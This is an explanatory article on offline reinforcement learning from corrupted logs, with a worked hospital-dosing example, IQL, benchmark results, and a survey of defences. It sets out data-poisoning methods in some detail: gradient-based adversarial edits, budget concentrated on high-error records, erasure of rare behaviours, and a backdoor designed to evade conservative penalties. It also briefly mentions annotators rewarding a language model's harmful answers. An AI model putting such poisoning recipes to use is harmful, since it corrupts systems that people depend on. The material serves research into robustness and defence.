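# Offline reinforcement learning from noisy and attacked data: corrupted states, rewards and transitions

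## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what does it mean for its data to be corrupted?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns a rule for acting from a fixed set of recorded experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior after observing the results of its actions. Such trials can be expensive or dangerous in medicine, driving and robotics, but hospitals and vehicle operators already hold large logs of past decisions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares the log to the training set in supervised learning, with the difference that the learned rule must earn reward when it acts in the real environment. Older papers call the field batch reinforcement learning.

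Data corruption means that entries in the log differ from what actually happened. This can occur because a sensor fails, someone mistypes an entry, or someone tampers with the data. The log is the algorithm's only source of information about the environment, and the algorithm runs no trials of its own, so nothing that happens during training exposes the errors.

### Transitions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the state that follows, a reward function $r(s, a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward with every step of delay. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

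$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The dataset $D$ is a collection of transitions (s, a, r, s'). The policy that produced them, which is often unknown, is called the behaviour policy.

In a hypothetical treatment log from an intensive care ward, each record covers four hours. The state s holds the patient's blood pressure and test results, the action a is the dose of a drug, the reward r scores how the patient fared, and the next state s' holds the readings at the end of the four hours. The behaviour policy is the way the ward's physicians chose doses.

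Two functions describe how good things look from a given point. V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state. For a policy π they define each other:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

An algorithm can use the second equation to learn from a log. Each record contains r and s', so the algorithm can compute the Bellman target r + γV(s') from its current estimate of V and move Q(s, a) towards it. Repeated passes over the log propagate value estimates, along with any errors in them, from later states to earlier ones.

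Suppose γ is 0.9, a true record has a reward of 1, and V(s') is 10. The Bellman target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A fault has a different effect depending on which field it is in.

| Field | Fault in the log | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| State s | The cuff shows a blood pressure of 60 when the true figure is 90 | The target stays at 10, but it trains Q for a condition the patient did not have |
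| Action a | A nurse types 50 mg for a dose of 5 mg | The target of 10 credits a dose that nobody gave |
| Reward r | A coding error turns +1 into −1 | The target falls to 8 |
| Next state s' | The laboratory files the results of a much sicker patient, for whom V is 2 | The target falls to 2.8 |

In an unbroken log, the next state (s') of one record is also the state (s) of the following record, so a faulty reading would normally appear in both places. Experiments usually corrupt the two separately. For example, *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), whose definitions several later papers adopt, alters s and s' independently, so the harm from each can be measured.

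### Why offline methods stay close to the data

Classical Q-learning sets V(s') to the highest Q value among all actions available in s'. With a fixed log, these include actions that the log does not contain. A neural network has to extrapolate the Q value of a dose that no physician ever gave. Its estimates are too high for some of these doses and too low for others, and taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, give this overestimation as the reason most offline methods modify either the value function or the policy. An online program would try the dose, observe a poor result and lower the estimate, but an offline program cannot try it, so the inflated value passes into the targets of earlier states.

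This difficulty is more generally called distributional shift, because the algorithm trains on one distribution of states and actions and the finished policy meets another. Levine and colleagues restate a known result showing that the problem remains even when the log gives the optimal action for every state in it. If a policy trained to copy those actions errs with probability e on states like the recorded ones, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes over an episode of H steps grows as H²e, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states in which more mistakes follow. If the learner can also obtain optimal actions for the states that its own policy reaches, the bound grows only as He. For an episode of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the first expression is 100 and the second is 1.

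*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two main remedies. One keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, and the other, pessimism, learns value estimates below the true values so that the policy is less likely to choose actions with little support in the data. Behaviour cloning is the extreme case of the first remedy. It imitates the recorded actions by supervised learning and uses neither rewards nor next states, so false entries in those two fields cannot affect it. However, it also cannot tell good recorded decisions from bad ones.

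Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a pessimistic method that adds a term to the training loss to lower the Q values of actions outside the data. EDAC and MSG train an ensemble of Q functions, treat disagreement among them as uncertainty, and use a lower confidence bound on the value of unseen actions.

All of this assumes that the log is accurate. If typing errors have put doses of 50 mg among the records, a constraint that keeps the policy near the recorded doses also keeps it near the errors. Pessimism lowers values where records are missing, but a false record counts as evidence and can make a bad action appear better supported. Yang, Zhong and colleagues make the same distinction in explaining their own defence. They say that conventional methods penalise actions outside the dataset, whereas corruption calls for a penalty on uncertain records inside it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024),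 in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, likewise attribute poor performance in clean environments to training that ties policies to a corrupted distribution.

### Implicit Q-learning

Several of the defences against corruption build on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and colleagues designed for clean data to avoid evaluating unseen actions during training. They begin with the target r + γQ(s', a'), where a' is the next action in the log. This target uses only recorded actions, but it gives the value of the behaviour policy as a whole, averaging its good decisions with its bad ones. IQL instead uses expectile regression to estimate the value of the better recorded actions.

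An expectile generalises the mean. For a number τ between 0 and 1, the τ-expectile of a random quantity x is the value m that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_2^\tau(x-m)\big],\qquad L_2^\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 the loss weighs errors in both directions equally, and m is the ordinary mean. At τ = 0.9 it weighs values above m nine times as heavily as values below m, so the estimate moves up. If the log contains two equally frequent actions for a state, with Q values of 0 and 10, the expectile is exactly 10τ: 5 at τ = 0.5, 7 at τ = 0.7, and close to the maximum of 10 as τ approaches 1.

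The algorithm then trains three networks with three losses:

$$L_V(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[L_2^\tau\big(Q_{\hat\theta}(s,a)-V_\psi(s)\big)\Big]$$

$$L_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V_\psi(s')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

$$L_\pi(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q_{\hat\theta}(s,a)-V_\psi(s))\big)\,\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

ψ, θ and φ are the network parameters, and $\hat\theta$ is a slowly updated copy of θ that stabilises training. Kostrikov and colleagues write the policy objective without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) includes the sign, so all three objectives are losses to minimise.

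The first loss fits V to an upper expectile of Q over the recorded actions. The second fits Q to the Bellman target by squared error. A single expectile loss on r + γQ(s', a') would be simpler, but it would give too much weight to lucky outcomes, since a patient may recover by chance after a useless dose. With two losses, the expectile applies only to differences between actions, and the squared error averages over what happened after each action. This average includes a false next state as if it were a real outcome of the treatment.

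The third loss trains the policy by weighted imitation. Each recorded action is weighted in proportion to the exponential of β times its advantage, Q − V, which measures how much better the action is than the state's value. At β = 0 every action has the same weight and the method reduces to behaviour cloning. At β = 3 an action with an advantage of 1 has a weight of about 20, and one with an advantage of −1 has a weight of about 0.05. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weights at 100. They used τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for simulated walking robots, and τ = 0.9 and β = 10 for Ant Maze, a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze. Their implementation also trains two Q functions and uses the smaller value when it updates V and the policy. The policy appears in neither value loss, so its mistakes do not affect V or Q.

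In theory, as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value attainable with actions in the dataset. Larger values of τ also make the optimisation harder, so in practice τ must be tuned. On the four medium and large Ant Maze tasks, where the data contain few or no near-optimal routes, behaviour cloning scored 0.0 each time and IQL scored between 39.6 and 71.2. These scores are normalised so that an expert policy scores 100. Unlike plain imitation, IQL uses value functions, which let it join useful pieces of different failed attempts.

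In a smaller demonstration, Kostrikov and colleagues trained on one optimal path through a U-shaped maze and 99 paths of random actions, and they describe that dataset as heavily corrupted by suboptimal actions. They use "corrupted" in a different sense, because the records of the random paths are all accurate, and they are useful evidence about which decisions to avoid.

IQL is still standard teaching material; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same three components. Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that IQL withstood most kinds of data corruption better than the ensemble methods, and their ablations suggested that the imitation step was the main reason.

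### Random and adversarial corruption

Random corruption is noise added without regard to its effect on learning. Worn sensors and careless typists produce similar noise, although real faults seldom follow the uniform distributions used in experiments. Adversarial corruption consists of changes chosen to harm the learned policy. Paid annotators could introduce either kind. For example, Yang, Zhong and colleagues describe annotators who, by accident or on purpose, assign high rewards to a language model's harmful answers.

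The simulated adversary has the clean dataset and uses it to train an EDAC agent. To attack a state, an action or a next state, it searches within a fixed distance of the true entry for the replacement with the lowest value under that agent's Q functions. To attack a reward, it simply multiplies the recorded value by a negative number, which requires no trained agent. It doesn't need to know anything about the algorithm that will later train on the altered data. However, a low Q value is only a proxy for harm to the policy trained on that data. An attacker who could optimise that harm directly might do more damage, so results against this adversary do not establish worst-case robustness.

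### What an attacker can change

Theoretical work usually assumes a stronger attacker. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts a model from robust statistics in which the attacker inspects all N clean transitions and replaces up to cN of them with any transitions it chooses, where c is the corruption rate. The learner sees only the corrupted dataset. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same attack model to data in which people compare pairs of recorded behaviours, and requires c to be below one half so that false samples cannot outnumber true ones.

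Zhang and colleagues also consider two weaker attackers. One can change only the rewards. The other, an oblivious attacker, knows the distribution the records come from but has not seen the records themselves. These restrictions help less than one might expect, because the paper's lower bound on the unavoidable loss holds for both attackers.

Experiments more often limit the attacker to one field, such as the reward. The attacker changes that field in a fraction c of the records, and the corruption scale ε bounds the size of the change. In simultaneous corruption, Yang, Zhong and colleagues draw the records separately for states, actions, rewards and next states, so the share of records with a fault is higher than c. At c = 0.2, the chance that a record is not selected in any of the four draws is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so about 59% of the records have at least one altered field.

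Another approach lets the attacker change every record but limits the total corruption. In their analysis of IQL, Yang, Zhong and colleagues define ζ as the sum of the corruption sizes over the whole dataset. Their guarantee permits c = 1, and its corruption term shrinks to zero if ζ grows more slowly than N. A sensor that adds the same amount of noise to every reading fails this condition because ζ then grows in proportion to N, so collecting more data from it does not make the term vanish.

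### False records and changed environments

Robustness has two meanings in offline reinforcement learning. Training-time robustness is the ability to learn well from corrupted data, as tested in a clean environment. Test-time robustness is the ability to act well when something disturbs the observations or the environment after training. In the hospital, training-time robustness concerns errors in old charts, while test-time robustness concerns faults in a new patient's bedside monitor. Much of the earlier work on robust offline learning addresses test-time robustness and assumes clean training data.

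A defence against test-time disturbances need not help with corrupted training data. A policy that prescribes nearly the same dose for nearly the same readings will tolerate a slightly inaccurate monitor. But if the charts it learned from attribute a recovery to the wrong dose, it will prescribe that dose for similar readings too. Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that methods built for test-time disturbances are not robust when the training data are perturbed and the test environment is clean. The distinction is less clear when a policy continues to train after deployment. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) addresses that case, with corruption in the old log or in the newly collected data.

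The same paper uses the term "dynamics attack" for noise on the recorded next state. The name invites a misunderstanding, because the dynamics of the environment stay as they were and only the account of them is wrong. A real change in dynamics is the subject of distributionally robust offline learning. There the log truthfully describes one hospital and the policy will work in another, where patients respond somewhat differently. Such methods define an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible environments and seek the policy whose worst result across the set is best:

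$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If the next states in the log are false, an algorithm that builds this set around dynamics estimated from the log will center it on the wrong dynamics. Making the set wide enough to include the true environment anyway would restore the guarantee, but the algorithm would then be too cautious in states where the records were accurate.

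## How is corruption simulated, and how badly do ordinary methods fail?

Logs with real errors rarely come with a correct copy for comparison, so researchers usually corrupt an accurate simulated log themselves. The usual corruption procedures come from Yang, Zhong and colleagues (ICLR 2024). Later papers reuse them, often with the same settings.

### The standard test

The data come from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. The tasks use three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Walker2d, a two-legged walker; and Hopper, which has one leg. For each robot, the "medium-replay" dataset holds the experience an agent gathered while learning online, so it mixes poor early attempts with better later ones. Because of this mix, Yang, Zhong and colleagues consider the dataset closer to real logs.

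In the main experiments, the corruption rate c is 0.3, the corruption scale ε is 1, and the procedure corrupts one field at a time. Each algorithm trains for 3 million steps on the corrupted dataset. The resulting policy then runs for 10 episodes of up to 1,000 steps in the uncorrupted simulator. The published scores are normalised and averaged over four training runs with different random seeds.

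To corrupt states at random, the procedure picks cN of the N records and adds noise to each dimension of the state separately:

$$\hat s = s+\lambda\odot\mathrm{std}(s),\qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^{d}.$$

Here d is the number of dimensions, std(s) holds the standard deviation of each dimension across the dataset, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, the recorded angle changes by at most 0.2 radians. Actions and next states receive noise of the same form. For rewards, the procedure replaces the true value with one drawn uniformly from [−30ε, 30ε]. Yang, Zhong and colleagues introduced the factor of 30 because the algorithms tolerated small random changes to rewards.

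The adversarial recipes use the policy $\pi_p$ of the EDAC agent trained on the clean data, and $Q_p$, the average of its ensemble of Q functions. The attacker replaces a state, an action or a next state with

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{x\in B(s)}Q_p(x,a),\qquad \hat a=\arg\min_{x\in B(a)}Q_p(s,x),\qquad \hat s'=\arg\min_{x\in B(s')}Q_p\big(x,\pi_p(x)\big),$$

where B contains every point within ε standard deviations of the true entry in each dimension. The search uses projected gradient descent. It starts from a point in B, takes 100 gradient steps with a step size of 0.01 to lower $Q_p$, and clips the result back into B after every step. An attacked action keeps its original reward and next state, so the record shows a poor action followed by the consequences of a better one.

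The attack replaces a reward r with −εr, which is often a smaller change than random corruption makes. A return of 3,000 over 1,000 steps averages 3 per step. At ε = 1, the attack turns a reward of 3 into −3, while random corruption can turn it into 25.

### Scores under random corruption

The table gives results for methods that were not designed to handle corruption. SQL (sparse Q-learning) is related to IQL and also trains its policy by weighted imitation. Decision Transformer is a sequence model that predicts each action from the preceding states, actions and rewards. The four field columns are means over the three robots, computed from the scores of Yang, Zhong and colleagues. The last column is their figure for the average performance loss relative to training on clean data.

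| Method | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states | Mean | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 0.4% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 68.5% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 61.5% |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 42.3% |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 45.0% |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 31.2% |
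| Decision Transformer | 51.1 | 20.7 | 60.9 | 51.1 | 46.0 | not given |

The same method can do very well when one field is corrupted and fail when another is. EDAC has the best score when actions are corrupted, but with corrupted states or next states its policy does about as well as acting at random. Corruption rates below 30% can also cause this kind of failure. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues varied the corruption rate c on Walker2d, EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive at 0.1 for every field except actions.

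IQL loses less on average, but when next states are corrupted its mean score falls to 18.6, below behaviour cloning's 23.8. Its scores in this case vary widely between robots, with 36.7 on HalfCheetah, 17.7 on Walker2d and 1.3 on Hopper. Yang, Zhong and colleagues link the failure to extreme values in the Bellman targets.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested whether IQL needs its imitation step by keeping its value functions but training the policy to choose the action with the highest Q value. With all four fields corrupted at a rate of 0.1, the score on Hopper and Walker2d dropped to nearly zero, well below behaviour cloning. This is good evidence that IQL needs the imitation step, but it doesn't show that weighted imitation is enough, because SQL also uses it and scores only 3.3 with false states.

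Decision Transformer has the highest mean in the table. It processes whole trajectories, where s' is the state at the following step, so corrupting s is the same test as corrupting s' and the two columns match. Yang, Zhong and colleagues attribute its good score with corrupted states to its use of history, since a policy that uses several past states depends less on any one of them. It performs poorly when actions are corrupted.

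With only four seeds, small differences between methods mean little. IQL scores 69.7 on Hopper with false rewards, with a reported spread of ±18.8, and CQL scores 19.9 ± 21.3 on HalfCheetah with false actions.

### Small losses and poor policies

Behaviour cloning loses only 0.4%, but two features of the calculation make that figure look better than it is, so the figure alone doesn't show that behaviour cloning is the best choice for corrupted data.

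Behaviour cloning's loss is relative to its own score on clean data, which is low. It ignores rewards and next states, so its 23.8 in those two columns is also its clean score. The medium-replay log covers an agent's whole training, so a policy that imitates all of it learns the agent's mistakes as well as its successes. Even after losing 31.2%, IQL scores almost 20 points more than behaviour cloning does on clean data.

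The average also includes those two columns, where the loss is always zero. Under adversarial corruption, its average loss is 13.4%, almost entirely because corrupting the actions cuts its score by about half, from 23.8 to 11.6.

### Scores under adversarial corruption

Every method in the main comparison has a lower mean score under adversarial corruption. IQL falls to 33.1, which is 46.0% below its mean on clean data. EDAC falls to 21.7 (down 71.2%), CQL to 26.6 (66.8%), SQL to 25.8 (57.5%) and MSG to 13.7 (69.9%).

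The attack on actions accounts for most of the difference between IQL's mean score under random noise and its mean under attack. With corrupted actions, IQL's score drops from 63.3 under random noise to 31.0 under attack. With corrupted next states, it drops from 18.6 to 9.3. The other two scores barely change, going from 33.5 to 34.4 with corrupted states and from 59.1 to 57.8 with corrupted rewards.

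Adversarial corruption of states often does less damage than random corruption. Six of the seven methods in the table have a higher mean score with adversarial states than with random ones, and CQL's score is about twice as high (48.3 versus 23.7). EDAC also does better with reversed rewards (39.6) than with random ones (15.2), which is less surprising given how large the random rewards can be. The label "adversarial" describes how the attacker chose the changes, so a method that performs well under adversarial corruption may still perform badly under ordinary noise.

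Doubling the corruption scale to 2 widens the gap between random and adversarial corruption. On Walker2d and Hopper, IQL's mean score barely changes under random corruption, from 47.6 to 46.6, but falls from 33.5 to 20.8 under adversarial corruption.

### Other datasets change the ranking

Yang, Zhong and colleagues repeated the random test on "medium-expert" logs, which are half expert demonstrations and half data from a mediocre policy. IQL's mean score rises to 81.5. Its lowest score now comes with false states (55.1) rather than false next states (83.5), and it scores more than 90 with false actions or rewards. Behaviour cloning, with better examples to imitate, scores 69.3 and overtakes CQL at 64.2. EDAC stays low at 19.4.

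On four Ant Maze tasks the order changes again. These tasks were so sensitive to corruption that the experimenters reduced c to 0.2 and the scale for states and next states to 0.3. Behaviour cloning, Decision Transformer and EDAC all scored 0.0. IQL averaged 49.0 with false actions, 18.1 with false next states, 5.6 with false rewards and 4.8 with false states. False rewards had been one of the milder cases for IQL on the walking robots, but in the maze the robot earns reward only for reaching the goal. Which field is more dangerous to corrupt therefore depends on the kind of log and the task.

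Several later papers keep the same recipes but vary the amount and type of data. *ADG* (2025) keeps the rate of 0.3 and scale of 1 but adds two sets of manipulation tasks, Kitchen and Adroit. It also tests Gaussian noise and logs cut to 10% or 1% of their original size, citing earlier findings that corruption does more harm when data are scarce. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* corrupts the old log at one rate and newly collected data at another.

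The meaning of terms such as "mixture" can vary between papers. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also corrupts 30% of the data, and its mixture covers states, actions and rewards. The "full-element" corruption in ADG covers the same three. Neither includes separate corruption of next states, which hurt IQL most in the original test.

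### What the recipes leave out

The random corruption methods draw new noise for every selected record, but equipment often fails more consistently. A badly calibrated blood pressure cuff may read 10 points too low for three months, and a sensor's error may grow slightly each week. Because such errors point in the same direction, averaging over many similar records doesn't cancel them the way it partly cancels independent errors.

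The recipes also alter s and s' independently, which breaks the link between consecutive records. Yang, Zhong and colleagues defend this because they want to measure each field's effect separately, because faults can arise after a program has loaded separate transitions into memory, and because theoretical work permits arbitrary changes to a transition. These are fair reasons for using independent changes in a diagnostic test, but such changes do not model a faulty sensor.

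*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes adversaries who interfere during data collection, and can change arbitrarily many steps of a trajectory, from those who edit selected transitions in the finished log and leave the later ones unchanged. The standard test simulates only the second kind.

Real datasets have other irregularities. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes large robot datasets that mix different machines, camera positions, control delays and operators of unequal skill. An unrecorded delay, for example, would pair each action in a trajectory with the consequences of an earlier one. Adding noise to individual records, even 30% of them, doesn't reproduce this kind of error.

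The published scores of tuned defences may be higher than a user could achieve. Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested several settings of their own defence, RIQL, and reported different choices for each robot and each corrupted field, though they kept the two main settings of IQL and RIQL fixed. A hospital that suspects errors in its charts would not know which field to tune for, and it could not try out candidate policies on patients to find the best settings.

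### Attackers with a better plan

The standard attacker chooses its records at random and spends the same budget on each. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, concentrate the changes on records with a large temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the Bellman target and the current Q value. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the size of the change to record i and B is the total budget, their attacker solves

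$$\max_{\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|\,\varepsilon_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i^2\le B.$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero makes each $\varepsilon_i$ proportional to $|\delta_i|$. For two records with errors 8 and 1, splitting the budget evenly gives an objective of about 6.4√B, and splitting it proportionally gives about 8.1√B. The proportional split is optimal only for this objective, which Qiu and colleagues justify by using a record's error to approximate its influence on the trained network and ignoring the curvature of the loss.

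One experiment compared four attacks on Walker2d. At the most damaging of seven budget settings, a CQL agent's return fell from 3,718 with clean data to 3,152 with random noise, 2,129 with gradient-based changes to randomly chosen records, 929 with equal changes to high-error records, and 681 with the proportional attack. IQL started much lower, at 1,779, and ended at 1,197.

At the mildest setting, the proportional attack reduced IQL's return by 14.2% and CQL's by 27.6%, but CQL's return was still higher, at 2,693 compared with IQL's 1,527. The paper claims that the proportional attack is the strongest, but in one CQL setting equal changes did more damage, leaving a return of 859 compared with 924 under proportional changes.

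*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reduces the data's coverage instead. The attacker clusters similar state-action pairs, finds short behaviour patterns that are rare in the log, and alters them until they resemble common ones. If a car's log contains mostly straight driving, erasing its few turns leaves the policy with no other data from which to learn turning. Altering 1% of the data, with changes limited to 5% of the original magnitude, reduced returns by an average of 83% across three walking robots and the CARLA driving simulator. The reduction was 90% when the attacker first trained an agent to extract features from the data.

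Behaviour cloning was no safer than the other methods. On Hopper its return fell from 3,450 to 384. In the standard test, adversarial changes to the actions in 30% of the Hopper records lowered its score only from 19.5 to 15.5. The datasets differ, since behaviour cloning was far stronger on the clean data of Zhou and colleagues. Even so, it is surprising that plain imitation lost almost 90% of its return when 99% of its examples were intact, and the result needs independent replication.

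The same paper has some evidence that errors on consecutive steps do slightly more harm than scattered ones. With 1% of the Walker2d data altered, CQL scored 478 when the changes fell on consecutive steps and 539 when they were scattered through the same sequences, compared with 3,132 on clean data. An attacker chose the steps in both cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about a drifting sensor. Zhou and colleagues leave correlated perturbations to future work.

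*CS-GBA* (2026) presents a backdoor attack, which plants a trigger in the training data so that the attacker can later provoke bad behaviour. Conservative methods such as CQL can make crude attacks ineffective because they penalise triggers that look unlike the rest of the data. The CS-GBA attack is designed to get around this penalty and alters about 5% of the data, targeting high-error records. The main comparisons by Qiu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues test attacks on ordinary offline methods, so they do not show how well a defence designed for corruption would work against an attacker who had studied it.

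### Noisy behaviour and disturbed deployment

Two 2026 papers use "corruption" to mean noise in the behaviour that produced the log, much as Kostrikov and colleagues did for their U-shaped maze. Both use OGBench, a newer benchmark of navigation and manipulation tasks. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) makes 20%, 30% or 40% of actions uniformly random during data collection. Its method, DriftQL, did best at every rate on a single-cube task. In a large ant maze, another method, ReBRAC, scored higher than DriftQL at the lower rates but lower at 40%.

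*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses data from expert policies with Gaussian noise added to their actions. On a task with three cubes, the paper's method lost little performance, while all but one of the other methods failed completely. The robot performed the noisy actions, so the log is accurate. The log in *Drift Q-Learning* is also accurate if the robot carried out the random actions, and a change to the collection rule suggests that it did.

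Tests of deployment include the most varied faults. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 17 robust algorithms under 273 configurations of disturbance, including delays in the control loop, changes that evolve over time and several disturbances at once. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The disturbance a method claimed to handle did not reliably predict where it did well. The benchmark's robust offline methods target changes in dynamics, observations or the meaning of a task, and none is included to handle false training records. Applying a comparable set of delays and drifts to the training log would fill many of the gaps in the standard test.

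## When do wrong rewards matter?

On the walking robots, IQL did far better with false rewards than with false next states. This is partly because random reward errors shrink the true rewards on average but leave their order unchanged.

### What random errors do to the average

Suppose that chance alone decides which records change. The random recipe replaces 30% of the rewards with noise that averages zero, so an action with a true reward of r has an expected recorded reward of 0.7r. The attack replaces r with −εr. At ε = 1 and a corruption rate c of 0.3, the expected reward is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. In general it is

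$$(1-c)\,r-c\,\varepsilon\,r=\big[1-c(1+\varepsilon)\big]\,r.$$

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number multiplies the return of every policy by that number, so the best policy stays the best. The factor in brackets is positive as long as

$$c<\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 1, this allows the attack to reverse almost half of the rewards. At ε = 2, the limit is one third, and the standard corruption rate of 30% leaves a factor of only 0.1. Beyond the limit, the factor is negative, so the policy that looks best on the corrupted rewards is the worst under the true rewards.

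The noise still makes learning harder. For a true reward of 3, the random recipe produces recorded rewards with a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 9.6, because the false values range from −30 to 30. Reversal gives a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.7. To tell an action worth 3 from an action worth 2, with a gap between their averages of twice its standard error, a learner needs about 1,500 records of each action under the random recipe and about 270 under reversal. This is consistent with EDAC scoring lower with random rewards than with reversed ones, although other causes are possible.

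The recipes draw the noise only once, so training on the same records repeatedly does not average it out. The network has to average over similar records instead, and rarely tried actions have few of these. If an action appears in three records and each reward has a 30% chance of being reversed, at least two are reversed 22% of the time, and the average then has the wrong sign. A related problem may explain why false rewards did so much harm in Ant Maze, where the informative records are few and located at the goal, while large random rewards are scattered over the whole maze.

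Shrinking the rewards also changes how some algorithms behave, even with unlimited data. If all advantages in IQL shrink to 0.4 of their size, its imitation weights change as if β had dropped from 3 to 1.2. An action with a true advantage of 1 then gets a weight of about 3.3 instead of 20, so the policy moves towards behaviour cloning.

### When the attacker picks the records

The calculation requires every action to have the same share of false rewards. If c(s, a) is the share for action a in state s, the expected reward of that action is [1 − c(s, a)(1 + ε)] r(s, a). An attacker who chooses which records to corrupt can make the bracketed factor small for good actions only.

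In a hypothetical set of 100 records of similar patients from the intensive care log, 30 patients received drug A, with a reward of 3 each, and 70 received drug B, with a reward of 2 each. Reversing the sign of 30 rewards chosen at random leaves expected averages of 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so A still looks better. Reversing just six of drug A's rewards lowers its average to 1.8, below B's 2, so B looks better. The standard attack, which reverses rewards at random, is therefore a weak test of what an attacker could do by changing rewards.

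### Training on entirely wrong rewards

Some offline methods perform well even when every reward is wrong, which is far beyond the limit calculated above. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced all the rewards in a log with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: IQL, CQL, Decision Transformer, and two provably pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI.

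The table gives their normalised scores on two Hopper logs. The "medium" log comes from a single mediocre policy, and "medium-replay" is the mixed log used in the standard corruption test. In the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the records in which the robot falls, so the third column gives results with true rewards and the same records removed.

| Log and method | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
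|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium: PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| Medium: IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Medium: CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Medium: Decision Transformer | 62.4 | not tested | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Medium-replay: ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Medium-replay: PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
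| Medium-replay: IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Medium-replay: CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Medium-replay: Decision Transformer | 84.0 | not tested | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

On the medium log, ATAC scored higher with each of the wrong rewards than with the true ones. Behaviour cloning scored 53.3, so ATAC was doing more than imitating the log. With negated rewards, its hopper stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 with true rewards and 457 in the log.

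Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with how people collect data. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and with the falls removed, the log contains nothing about what happens afterwards. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to whatever the log does not cover, so it learns to avoid falling. In most Hopper and Walker2d logs, the longest episodes also have the highest returns, and a policy that stays upright for long enough usually moves forward.

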